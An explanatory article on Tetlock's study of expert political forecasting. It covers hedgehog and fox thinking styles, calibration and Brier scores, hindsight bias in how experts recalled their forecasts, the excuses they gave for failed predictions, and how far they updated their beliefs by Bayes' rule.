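# Hedgehogs, foxes and hindsight bias in Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment

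## How Tetlock collected forecasts and told hedgehogs from foxes

In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* that experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what later happened than they actually had. The error was larger among "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, than among "foxes", who combine many partial ideas and doubt grand theories.

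Psychologists call this tendency hindsight bias. Once people know an outcome, they overstate how likely they had thought it beforehand. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a voter who in August 2008 puts Barack Obama's chance of winning the presidency at about 60 percent. After he wins in November, the same voter concludes that the chance in August was at least 80 percent. Roese and Vohs separate three forms of the bias. Memory distortion means misremembering one's own earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that, given the circumstances, nothing else could have happened. Foreseeability is the belief that one personally knew, or could have known, what was coming. One form can occur without another, as when the voter remembers the 60 percent exactly but still thinks that Obama was bound to win.

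To test for memory distortion, Tetlock asked forecasters to recall the probabilities they had given before he showed them the record. The recall error is the remembered probability of the outcome that occurred minus the recorded probability, so someone who wrote down 60 percent and remembers 80 has a recall error of 20 points. Roese and Vohs point out that knowing an outcome is useful for present and future decisions, but becomes a problem when it influences people's judgment of what they or others could have known at the time.

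### The forecasting study

A recall test needs a written forecast from before the event. Tetlock had thousands from a project he began in 1984 as a newly tenured professor at Berkeley. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a conference interview, he traces the idea to a debate over the Soviet Union's future. Liberals feared that the Reagan administration was driving the Soviet leadership back towards Stalinism, and conservatives thought that the system could not change. Nobody expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's, yet each camp easily explained them afterwards.

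Over roughly twenty years, Tetlock questioned 284 experts, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, according to a review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that he had to promise them anonymity to get their cooperation and that there was no formal competition. The experts' public reputations did not depend on their answers, so they may not have tried very hard.

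Tetlock asked experts questions such as whether apartheid would end without violence, whether a coup would remove Gorbachev, and whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf. The main questions covered the next one, three or five years, and experts answered some inside their own field and others outside it. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that most of the forecasts could be checked by 2003, though a few small side exercises covered 25 years or more.

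A question usually offered three possible outcomes. For a country's GDP growth, these might be below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, and above 3.25 percent. The expert rated how likely each outcome was from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. Ratings of 2, 5 and 3 mean probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

Accounts of the study differ widely on the number of predictions. The journalist Dan Gardner and Tetlock give about 28,000 in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), and the 2014 article gives about 29,000. Other accounts give 82,361. The larger figure makes sense as a count of individual probabilities, because an expert who answers a question with three possible outcomes makes one forecast but writes down three numbers, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450.

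### Calibration, discrimination and the headline results

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If an expert gives an 80 percent probability to each of fifty outcomes and forty of them happen, the expert is perfectly calibrated at that level. If only thirty happen, the expert is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The experts' actual gap was often about that large. In the interview, Tetlock says that when experts were 85 percent confident, the event happened roughly 65 or 70 percent of the time.

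Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. Suppose Anna and Ben forecast ten elections, and the incumbent wins five. Anna gives the incumbent a probability of 0.5 every time. Ben gives 0.8 in five elections, of which the incumbent wins four, and 0.2 in the other five, of which the incumbent wins one. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help distinguish the wins from the losses.

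Both qualities are components of the Brier score, as Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, explain. In its simplest form this is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The score breaks down as follows:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + b(1 − b)

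Here b is the share of all the events that happen. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency with which events given that probability happen. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and b. Anna and Ben both have a calibration error of zero, and b is 0.5. Anna's discrimination is zero, so her score is 0.25. Ben's discrimination is (0.8 − 0.5)², or 0.09, so his score is 0.16.

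On average, the experts barely beat random guessing, which here means giving each of the three outcomes an equal chance, and they did slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of the book's scores, the best human forecasters could hardly account for more than 20 percent of the variation in outcomes, while the best class of models averaged 47 percent.

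Popular retellings often stop there and make the experts' record sound worse than it was. Tetlock and colleagues deny that the study showed experts to be no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees. It showed that experts struggled to outperform specialists from other fields. Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for unsophisticated forecasters, did far worse than the experts. The review also reports Bryan Caplan's objection that the answer format made random guessing look better than it should, because it left out absurd options such as growth of a million percent.

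### The hedgehog–fox scale

Experts differed in a way that averages did not show, and the best predictor of the difference was their style of thinking. Tetlock called the two styles "hedgehog" and "fox", labels he took from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had borrowed a line of ancient Greek poetry: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Gardner and Tetlock describe hedgehogs as using one analytical tool in many domains and being much more willing to call something "certain" or "impossible". When hedgehogs explained a forecast, they were more likely to say "moreover" than "however". Foxes drew on diverse sources, changed direction in mid-argument and were often happy to say "maybe".

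Tetlock measured thinking style with a questionnaire in which experts answered several items about their own thinking. The concept draws on need for closure, a measure of how much people prefer firm, simple answers and dislike ambiguity. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, describe it as also including a preference for parsimony in political explanation. The questionnaire places each expert on a continuum from hedgehog to fox, and the two groups overlap.

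The scale does not simply measure political views, since hedgehogs held many different ones and left–right ideology had no significant relation to accuracy. Extremity mattered mainly among hedgehogs, where those with extreme views did far worse than the moderates. The scale does not measure expertise either, as education, years of experience and access to classified information all failed to predict accuracy. Surprisingly, *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that hedgehogs forecast worse inside their own specialty than outside it, while foxes did better inside theirs.

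Fame is the trait most closely related to the hedgehog–fox distinction. Better-known experts were somewhat less accurate, and Atanasov and Himmelstein list a correlation of 0.33 between being in demand and being overconfident. The publisher's summary of Tetlock's book suggests this is because the media prize single-minded determination in pundits. But fame depends on an expert's audience, and Tetlock recorded it separately. The hedgehog–fox score had a correlation of 0.35 with calibration, and foxes were better calibrated.

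### Later tests of the distinction

A forecasting tournament launched in 2011 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, produced a far larger data set within a decade of Tetlock's book. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, won the tournament. Mellers and colleagues analyzed 743 of its volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events over two years. The volunteers took several tests before they began forecasting. One question described Berlin's hedgehog and fox and asked people to place themselves between the two on a five-point scale. Other tests measured need for closure and actively open-minded thinking, which is the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and take it seriously. In the table, a positive number means that people who scored higher on the measure made larger errors.

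| Measure | Correlation with forecasting error |
|---|---|
| More hedgehog than fox | 0.09 |
| Need for closure | 0.03 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Pattern-recognition test | −0.23 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | −0.49 |

Foxes still come out slightly ahead. A correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in accuracy, while 0.35 accounts for about 12 percent. Mellers and colleagues report that open-minded thinking was the only one of the three style measures with a significant relation to accuracy. That result deserves little weight, because 0.09 and 0.10 are nearly equal and, by the usual formula, a correlation of 0.09 among 743 people would itself pass the 5 percent threshold. The paper also describes the hedgehog measure as a single five-point question, but its summary statistics list scores from 1.9 to 6, which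 such a question cannot produce. Atanasov and Himmelstein mention that the project also used a ten-item scale, which may be the source of those scores.

There are several plausible explanations for why the effect shrank, but nobody has tested them against each other. One correlation used calibration and the other used the whole Brier score. Tournament volunteers were also already open-minded, averaging 5.9 out of 7 on that test, which leaves less room for style to make a difference. They got constant feedback on questions that stayed open for 109 days on average, and Tetlock and colleagues cite evidence that they were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters. If overconfidence is the hedgehog's main fault, there was little of it to find among these volunteers.

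Tetlock now tends to speak of active open-mindedness, which he says in the interview the earlier work called "foxiness". But measures of the two correlated at only −0.09 in the tournament, so the data do not support treating them as one trait. A 2005 finding about hedgehogs may therefore not hold for people who score low on open-mindedness.

Forecasters' written explanations support the distinction better than their descriptions of themselves do. In Tetlock's original study, experts whose explanations balanced one consideration against another were less overconfident, with a correlation of 0.37. Karvetski and colleagues found something similar in later tournaments. In the results tabulated by Atanasov and Himmelstein, this kind of reasoning correlated with accuracy at 0.20 in one sample and 0.28 in another, two or three times the figure for self-description. People may be poor judges of whether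 they are hedgehogs or foxes. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) sets out a scheme for coding explanations that includes open-mindedness among its patterns.

### The case for hedgehogs

The economist John Cochrane raised a different objection in Cato Unbound's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (2011). He argued that Tetlock had asked for unconditional forecasts of what will happen next. Economists mostly work on conditional forecasts, such as how much GDP would rise if the government passed a trillion-dollar stimulus. Cochrane thinks that sticking to a few principles is a strength in conditional forecasting, and that mixing many perspectives leads to confusion. His example is Milton Friedman, who in 1968 used simple theory to predict correctly that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down.

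Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* that finding examples is not the same as keeping systematic score. They thought the hypothesis worth testing but doubted it, because experts seem no better at predicting policy changes than at predicting their consequences, and because experts become less accurate as the combinations of events they judge grow more complex. Neither reason fully answers Cochrane's claim that hedgehogs understand the link between a policy and its effect, since someone can understand that link without knowing whether the policy will pass.

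The practical difficulty is more serious, because governments rarely enact exactly the policy that the forecaster had in mind, so the forecaster can argue that the condition was never met. The economist Robin Hanson, in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs*, suggested scoring only those forecasts whose conditions were met. That would work, but it would take many more forecasts to reach the same statistical power, and Tetlock's study already took a huge amount of work. So Cochrane's defense remains possible and largely untested. Friedman's success is weak evidence for it, because Cochrane picked that example after the outcome was known.

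Gardner and Tetlock found another defense of hedgehogs more plausible. Hedgehogs make bold forecasts, so when something really surprising happens, one of them has usually predicted it. They also raise a high rate of false alarms, and whether the hits justify these is a value judgment. Boldness does less harm when forecasts are averaged, because extreme errors in opposite directions cancel out. According to the review, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95 percent of individual hedgehogs. It was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, which beat only about 70 percent of individual foxes.

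Foxes have their own weakness, which is finding too many detailed scenarios believable. Tetlock asked some experts whether Quebec would secede from Canada, then split the question into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and economic downturns. The probabilities should still have summed to one, but the sums averaged 1.58 across all the experts and 2.09 among the foxes. When the foxes then adjusted their probabilities to sum to one, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

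## What experts remembered of their own forecasts

The recall test is older than Tetlock's project. Psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth used one on Israeli university students in 1972, the year President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, and reported the study in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974). *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (2016), a review of the field, credits that study and another by Fischhoff with starting research on hindsight bias.

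### The Nixon study

Fischhoff and Beyth gave students a list of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip by Nixon, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space program. The students gave each outcome a probability from 0 to 100 percent, without being told that a memory test would follow. Two weeks later for some groups and several months later for others, Fischhoff and Beyth handed out the same list in a different order and asked the students for the probabilities they had originally given. Students who could not remember a number were to give the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. The students then marked which events they thought had happened.

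Just under 120 students completed both stages. About three-quarters of them tended to remember too high a probability for events they believed had happened. Only 57 percent tended to remember too low a probability for events they believed had not happened, a share that could easily be due to chance.

Delay made the first error more common. The share of students showing it rose from 67 percent after two weeks to 84 percent after three to six months. For events that students thought had not happened, the share showing the bias fell from 64 percent to 51 percent. A chapter on hindsight published by the CIA (1999) reports, contrary to the original figures, that delay strengthened both errors.

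Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted straight lines to the median probability that students remembered at each level of the original forecast:

Event believed to have happened: remembered = 54 + 0.37 × original

Event believed not to have happened: remembered = 7 + 0.63 × original

The table applies these lines to three forecasts.

| Original forecast | Remembered, if the event seemed to have happened | Remembered, if it seemed not to have happened |
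|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 13% |
| 50% | 73% | 39% |
| 90% | 87% | 64% |

A student who gave an event 10 percent would typically remember giving it 58 percent if it seemed to have happened and 13 percent if it did not. Ordinary forgetting cannot easily explain that gap of about 44 points, because it should affect both memories in the same way. The lines are rough, and some of their points rest on five or fewer judgments. The order of the questionnaires may also have widened the gap, because a student unsure whether an event had happened could have guessed from the probability they had just written down.

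Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecasts before the trips what they would have said. These students' answers leaned towards the outcomes in much the same way. Making an explicit forecast therefore seems to do little to prevent hindsight bias in someone who later relies on memory.

Fischhoff and Beyth worried that these errors would stop people learning from surprises. A forecaster might give an event a 30 percent chance, see it happen, and remember having said 50. They may then resolve to prepare better for events with a 50 percent chance, which leaves them just as unprepared for the next event they rate at 30. The students had plenty of surprises to learn from, since they believed that 10 percent of the events they had given no chance had happened. But they later remembered having rated very few of the events that happened as unlikely.

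### Tetlock's recall test

Tetlock gave experts a similar test with a much longer gap. About five years after an expert's forecast, once the outcome was clear, the researchers asked the expert to recall the original probabilities and did not reveal the record until the expert had answered. Tetlock described this procedure in a 1998 article on part of the project, in which the researchers were able to question about 78 percent of the experts a second time. The article's results include no figures for recall.

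Chapter 4 of Tetlock's book reports that experts remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been. A chapter-by-chapter summary of the book and the review *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* both report that this error was larger among hedgehogs. According to the summary, experts made the opposite error about other people's forecasts, which they remembered as less accurate than they had been. Summaries and reviews of the chapter don't give the average size of these errors. *Everybody’s an Expert*, Menand's review for The New Yorker, adds that experts sometimes became defensive when the researchers pointed out the mismatch between their remembered and actual forecasts.

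Tetlock gives a figure for one question in *Superforecasting*, his 2015 book with Gardner, in a passage quoted by The Independent's *I thought Sunak would be PM here's what I got wrong* (2022). In 1988 he asked experts how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. The Soviet Union dissolved three years later. In 1992 and 1993 he reminded the experts of the question and asked them to recall their estimates. On average, they recalled estimates 31 percentage points higher than those they had given, and one expert who had said 20 percent remembered saying 70 percent.

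That expert's recall error is 70 − 20, or 50 points. The Brier score is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, for the real forecast and (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, for the remembered one. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25, so the expert did much worse than a coin toss but remembered doing much better.

The average error of 31 points is harder to interpret, because the passage gives neither the original estimates nor separate figures for hedgehogs and foxes. If the estimates averaged 19 percent and every expert had forgotten theirs and guessed 50, the average error would also be 31 points, with no hindsight bias. Total forgetting is unlikely, but one question with a surprising answer is not enough to tell how much of the error came from knowing the outcome. The Soviet collapse was also unusually dramatic, so the figure may not be typical of Tetlock's other questions.

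### Forgetting and room for error

Poor memory could also make hedgehogs look more biased than foxes when they are not. People who half-remember a number tend to fill the gap with something moderate, which raises low numbers and lowers high ones. With three possible outcomes, a natural guess is one third. If *w* is the share of the memory that has faded, then:

remembered = (1 − *w*) × recorded + *w* × 1/3

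Suppose a hedgehog gave 10 percent to the outcome that occurred, a fox gave it 40 percent, and both have lost 30 percent of the memory. The hedgehog remembers 17 percent (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 33.3) and the fox remembers 38 percent (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 33.3). The hedgehog's recall error is +7 points and the fox's is −2, although their memories are equally bad and the outcome has influenced neither of them.

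The limits of the probability scale have a similar effect. An expert who gave the actual outcome a 10 percent chance can later overstate that forecast by up to 90 points, while one who gave it 90 percent can overstate it by only 10. Hedgehogs made more extreme forecasts and more often missed badly, so they had more room to remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were.

Comparing hedgehogs and foxes who gave the same probability to the same outcome would deal with both problems. Dividing each recall error by the largest error possible in that direction would also adjust for the limits of the scale. An expert who gave 10 percent and remembers 40 is off by 30 of a possible 90 points, and one who gave 70 and remembers 80 is off by 10 of a possible 30, so both errors are a third of the maximum. Neither adjustment appears in the summaries of chapter 4, so the reported difference between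 hedgehogs and foxes could partly reflect how wrong each group was to begin with.

Tetlock's design rules out some other explanations. He compared each expert's memory with that expert's own written forecast, so differences between groups of people cannot explain the error. The forecasts were numbers, so nobody could reinterpret a vague phrase such as "a serious possibility" after the event. The 22 percent of experts missing from the second interview in the 1998 article are a smaller concern. The study may have underestimated the bias if the most embarrassed experts avoided that interview, but the missing experts may just as well have moved or been busy.

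The design lacks a group that tries to recall its forecasts without knowing the outcome. Such a group is hard to arrange for world events but easy for trivia. The CIA chapter describes an experiment in which about 320 people answered 75 factual questions and stated how confident they were. One group then tried to repeat 25 of its answers, and another did the same with the correct answers circled. The first group's errors show the effect of ordinary forgetting, so any extra shift in the second group comes from seeing the answers. The chapter reports that people who had seen the answers tended to remember having known more than they did.

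In another experiment, participants had no earlier forecast to remember. Five groups of 20 people read a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Those who read no ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 percent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2 percent. Being told that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21.3 percent to 38.4 percent. Across six experiments of this kind, with 547 participants, hearing that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled its perceived probability. Knowing an outcome can therefore distort judgment even without errors of memory.

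### Were the experts protecting their image?

Experts might also misremember because they want to look good, to the researchers or to themselves. The best evidence for this is how they remembered their rivals' forecasts. If knowing the outcome simply raised every remembered probability of it, rivals' forecasts would look better in memory too, but they looked worse. Forgetting could produce this pattern where an expert had been wrong and the rival right, since it would raise the expert's low probability and lower the rival's high one. But it would do the reverse where the expert had been right and the rival wrong, so over many questions the two effects should roughly cancel.

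The result about rivals, however, may not show that experts rewrote their memories to protect their reputations. An expert may never have known exactly what a rival predicted and, when asked to recall it, would have had to guess, perhaps from a stereotype of what people in the other camp say. That would still be unfair to rivals, but it would not be a distortion of memory.

Lying seems unlikely to explain much. Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity, and they knew he had their original answers. The defensiveness that Menand mentions is weak evidence either way, since an expert who honestly misremembered might also be annoyed at being corrected.

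The CIA chapter points out that the students in these experiments showed hindsight bias even though they had no personal stake in the results. Some participants learned about the bias beforehand and tried to compensate for it, but failed. The chapter says the bias is probably even stronger in foreign-affairs professionals, whose careers and self-esteem depend on being right. That is reasonable, but the chapter's own test of the idea was very small. Several intelligence analysts tried to recall their old estimates, and the chapter admits that the results were "not clear-cut". Suitable cases were hard to find because analysts rarely stated probabilities as numbers and it was often unclear whether the event they had forecast had happened.

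Fischhoff and Beyth explain hindsight bias without appealing to vanity. When people learn an outcome, they look for reasons why it happened. Facts that fit the explanation become prominent, and people forget or reinterpret those that don't. When they later try to recall a forecast, they start from this new understanding and adjust back towards the old one, but not far enough. The number they remember therefore falls between what they believed then and what they believe now.

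This could explain why hedgehogs would show more hindsight bias even after allowing for their larger misses. People who like firm answers and a single big explanation should be quicker to settle on a story that makes sense of the outcome, and should remember fewer of the facts that favored a different one. This is plausible, but testing it would require the matched comparison described above. The evidence that experts as a group show hindsight bias is much stronger than the evidence about why hedgehogs show more of it.

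### Recovering the old uncertainty

If people forget the facts that pointed to other outcomes, reminding them of those facts should help. Tetlock tried this in chapter 7 with scenario exercises, in which experts think through different ways that events could unfold. According to the summary of Tetlock's book, exercises that focused on actual past conditions moved the remembered forecasts partway back towards the real ones, for both hedgehogs and foxes.

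When experts were asked to imagine whole alternative histories, the probabilities they gave to the different possibilities added up to well over 100 percent. As in the Quebec exercise, the problem was worst among foxes. Each story becomes more believable as people fill in its details, and they do not lower the probabilities of the other stories enough to compensate. For example, an expert might imagine four ways that the Soviet Communist Party could have stayed in power and give each a 30 percent chance, which makes 120 percent before counting the possibility that it fell. The expert no longer thinks that the collapse was inevitable, but still does not remember the old forecast accurately.

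The CIA chapter suggests a simpler exercise, asking oneself, "If the opposite outcome had occurred, would I have been surprised?" An expert who would not have been surprised to see the party survive probably did not expect it to fall. Because the question raises only one alternative, it is less likely to inflate probability estimates. But the chapter says only that the question may help, and reports no experiment that tested it.

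In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, one hedgehog questioned whether hindsight bias needed correcting at all, suggesting that it may be useful because it unclutters the mind. The idea behind this is sensible, because someone who has learned how things turned out usually has better beliefs than before and may have little use for the old ones.

An example from Fischhoff and Beyth helps show where the hedgehog's argument goes wrong. Someone draws balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, putting each ball back. The first four draws give two of each color, so they estimate a 50 percent chance that the next ball will be blue. It is blue. They now have good reason to think blue balls are somewhat more common than they had supposed, and to expect blue a little more strongly next time, but their earlier estimate was still 50 percent. The hedgehog's reply justifies changing one's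 beliefs after an outcome, but not misremembering what they were before it.

Fischhoff and Beyth consider and reject a version of the hedgehog's argument, that people's present beliefs need to be right but they don't need to remember their past ones. They think present beliefs are usually distorted too, in that they make the past seem less surprising than it was. Forgetting old forecasts also makes it harder for overconfident people to notice their overconfidence. An expert who remembers every 20 percent forecast as 50 or 70 percent cannot discover from memory that events he or she considers unlikely happen quite often. Hedgehogs have the most to lose from this because they are the more overconfident group.

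### Hindsight in surveys of experts

Hindsight can affect experts' judgments even when nobody asks them to remember a forecast. Political scientists often measure things that are hard to count, such as the quality of a country's democracy, by asking experts to rate them. The Varieties of Democracy project does this across many countries and long periods, and some of the ratings concern years well in the past. Levick and Olavarria-Gambi (2020) argue in *Hindsight bias in expert surveys* that hindsight bias is a potential problem for such retrospective ratings. They write that researchers have long worried about such biases in surveys of the general public but have paid less attention to them in experts.

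Hindsight bias can distort expert ratings of democracy. Two experts might rate how independent a country's courts were in 2010, one doing so in 2011 and the other in 2020, after a president has dismissed the judges and taken control. The second expert may remember every warning sign from 2010 and give a lower rating, even though the courts were working normally at the time. If many experts do this, the data will show democracy weakening before each crisis, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the crises were easy to predict.

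This is closer to the belief that the outcome was inevitable than to the memory error Tetlock tested, since the second expert has no earlier rating to misremember. It is also harder to identify as a mistake. The president's success may reveal that the courts were already weak in 2010, just as the fifth ball was real evidence about the urn, and in that case the later rating is the better one. To prove bias, researchers would therefore need both a gap between early and late ratings and evidence from 2010, such as how often the courts ruled against the government and whether the government obeyed.

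## How experts defended failed forecasts

An expert can remember a failed forecast perfectly and still deny that it was much of a failure. Tetlock calls the arguments experts use to do this "belief-system defenses". The expert admits making the forecast and that something else happened, but argues that this does not count against the view behind the forecast.

Hindsight bias changes how experts remember their forecasts. An expert who gave the Soviet Communist Party's fall a 20 percent chance, but remembered saying 70, would see little to explain. An expert with a better memory might admit to the 20 percent but insist that the party fell only because of a freak event. A written record can correct the first expert's memory, but it cannot show whether the second is right about the cause.

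### The seven defenses

The chapter-by-chapter summary of Tetlock's book lists seven defenses. The table applies each to the same failed forecast, that the Soviet Communist Party would strengthen its hold on power between 1988 and 1993. Experts in Tetlock's study did mention the 1991 coup attempt, but the other replies in the table are invented.

| Defense | What the expert might reply |
|---|---|
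| Conditions not met | "I expected a crackdown if the leadership stayed united, and it split." |
| Outside shock | "The revolutions in Eastern Europe upset everything." |
| Almost happened | "The hardliners' coup in August 1991 nearly succeeded." |
| Only the timing was off | "Authoritarian rule will come back. It will just take longer." |
| Politics is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast these things, so one miss means nothing." |
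| The right mistake | "It was safer for the West to expect the worst." |
| Bad luck | "I gave a crackdown 80 percent, and the other 20 percent came up." |

Some of these replies are easier to check than others. Bad luck can reasonably explain one miss, but not the experts' overconfidence across thousands of forecasts.

The defense that a forecast was wrong only about timing is harder to judge. Russia did become more authoritarian again, but under different rulers and long after 1993. The strength of this defense depends on what the expert's theory originally implied about dates. If it implied nothing about them, the theory could never have been proved wrong.

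Experts who blame a failed forecast on the unpredictability of events should also stop taking credit for their successful forecasts. According to Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, forecasters who began the study thinking they were good at forecasting sounded like radical skeptics about it by the end.

Experts who use the "right mistake" defense confuse a forecast with a decision. Someone who thinks missing a crackdown would be far worse than raising a false alarm has good reason to prepare for a crackdown at a probability of 30 percent, but that doesn't justify calling the probability 80 percent.

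Pundits use the same defenses in public. From the Heart of Europe's *Everyone's an Expert* quotes Menand's example of Bush administration loyalists, who said their predictions about postwar Iraq were correct and only a little off on timing. Menand thinks such predictions mainly serve to make the pundit's own side feel good. Hanson argues similarly in Cato Unbound that people often make predictions to show loyalty to an ideology or to signal authority, and that bets would help because they carry real consequences. If Menand and Hanson are right, a weak excuse may do a pundit little harm, because the audience was not looking for accuracy.

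That cannot be the whole explanation for the experts in Tetlock's study, because they were anonymous. Some hedgehogs did say they were trying to influence events or attract reporters rather than forecast accurately. But according to the summary of Tetlock's book, this motive was unrelated to accuracy or to whether an expert was a hedgehog or a fox.

### The Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada

Tetlock's 1998 article, which described the recall test, also examined how experts defended themselves. Its second study covered forecasts about the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada. Once the outcomes were clear, the researchers went back to the experts and asked how they interpreted those outcomes.

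Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to become more authoritarian tended to say that the 1991 coup had almost succeeded. Those who had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue or harden tended to say that it could easily have done so without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. Psychologists call such claims close-call counterfactuals, a term that Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, credits to Daniel Kahneman.

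Experts whose forecasts had failed generally agreed with the defenses more than experts whose forecasts had come true. The exceptions were the close-call defense in Canada and the timing defense in South Africa. Quebec's 1995 independence referendum failed by little more than one percentage point, which may be why even experts who had correctly expected Canada to stay together could call it close. The South African exception arose perhaps because experts who had expected white rule to survive could hardly argue that their forecast would still come true later.

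In the article, Tetlock measured experts' need for closure instead of using the hedgehog–fox scale. The experts rated their agreement with eight statements on nine-point scales. One statement was about disliking questions that have many possible answers. Tetlock also asked the experts whether the twentieth century had to be as violent as it was. Two coders who did not know the study's hypotheses scored the written answers from 1 to 7 for how well the experts recognized opposing causes and fitted them together. An expert who blamed only nationalism and mass-produced weapons scored 1. Experts with a high need for closure tended to give less complex answers, and Tetlock combined the two measures into one.

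Among experts whose forecasts had failed, those with a higher need for closure used the defenses more. This supports the book's later finding that hedgehogs use them more, especially after serious mistakes. The written answers strengthen the result because they do not depend on how experts described their own thinking style.

The more confident experts had been in a forecast, the more they defended it after it failed. People with a high need for closure also tend to make more confident forecasts, so they may use more excuses partly because they have bigger mistakes to excuse. A fair test would compare experts who gave the same probability to the same failed forecast, as with recall errors.

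Experts who strongly defended a failed forecast tended to remain as confident in their views as before, while the others became less confident. The study cannot show whether the defenses kept these experts confident or whether they had already decided not to change their minds and looked for reasons afterwards.

In either case, experts learn little from being wrong. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) applied the old term "outcome-irrelevant learning structure" to the debate about Gorbachev, in which neither liberals nor conservatives revised their views when events contradicted them.

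### Reputational bets

To judge whether experts changed their minds as much as they should have, Tetlock asked them to make reputational bets before the outcome was known. Each expert stated how likely the outcome was if their own view of the world was right, how likely it was if a rival view was right, and how confident they were in their own view.

Bayes' rule turns these numbers into the confidence the expert should have once the outcome occurs:

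new confidence = (c × p) / (c × p + (1 − c) × q)

Here c is the expert's original confidence in their own view, p is the probability of the outcome if that view is right, and q is the probability of the outcome if the rival view is right. The rule assumes that one of the two views is right.

Suppose an expert is 80 percent confident in their own view, which gave an event a 10 percent chance, while the rival view gave it 60 percent. If the event happens, the expert's confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.20, or 40 percent. All the numbers come from the expert, so the calculation doesn't require anyone to decide which view is correct.

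Tetlock found that experts also make a mistake before the event, when they almost always forecast as if their own view were certainly right. With the same numbers, they would say 10 percent. An expert who is only 80 percent sure of their view should instead forecast 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60, or 20 percent, to allow for the chance that it is wrong.

After failed forecasts, hedgehogs changed their confidence by 19 percent of the amount that Bayes' rule prescribed, and foxes by 59 percent. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong. After successful forecasts, hedgehogs changed their confidence by 80 percent of the prescribed amount, and foxes by 60 percent.

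In the invented case, the expert's confidence should fall 40 points, from 80 percent to 40. A hedgehog who makes 19 percent of that change ends up at about 72 percent, and a fox who makes 59 percent of it ends up at about 56. If the event had not happened, confidence should have risen from 80 percent to 90, because the chance of that outcome was 90 percent on the expert's own view and 40 percent on the rival view. The hedgehog would have reached 88 percent and the fox 86.

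Updating less fully after failures than after successes does more damage than updating slowly after both. By the expert's own numbers, the event has a 20 percent chance of happening. Someone who follows Bayes' rule therefore has an 80 percent chance of gaining 10 points of confidence and a 20 percent chance of losing 40, which average out to zero. The hedgehog gains 8 points or loses 7.6, for an average gain of about 5 points per question, while the fox's average gain is less than a tenth of a point. Over many questions like this one, hedgehogs can grow more certain even if their view performs no better than they expected.

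### When false memory meets weak updating

An expert who misremembers a forecast also seems to need to change their mind less. Suppose the expert in the example remembers the 10 percent as 40 percent. The calculation becomes (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 0.32 / 0.44, so the expert's confidence only needs to fall to about 73 percent.

Experts also remembered rivals' forecasts as less accurate than they were. If an expert's own view gave 40 percent to an event that then happened, and the expert remembers the rival view's 60 percent as 40, both views seem to have given the event the same probability, and there is no reason to update.

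| Remembered probability, own view | Remembered probability, rival view | Confidence after the event |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 40% |
| 40% | 60% | 73% |
| 40% | 40% | 80% |

An expert who follows Bayes' rule perfectly but misremembers the 10 percent as 40 percent lowers their confidence by about 7 points instead of 40. That is 18 percent of the correct amount, close to the hedgehogs' 19 percent. The numbers in this example are invented, so the match is a coincidence, but the example shows that false memory alone could make a careful reasoner look stubborn. How much of the hedgehogs' weak updating came from memory and how much from excuses is unknown. Showing experts their original numbers before asking for their new confidence would remove the memory error, so any remaining failure to update would need another explanation.

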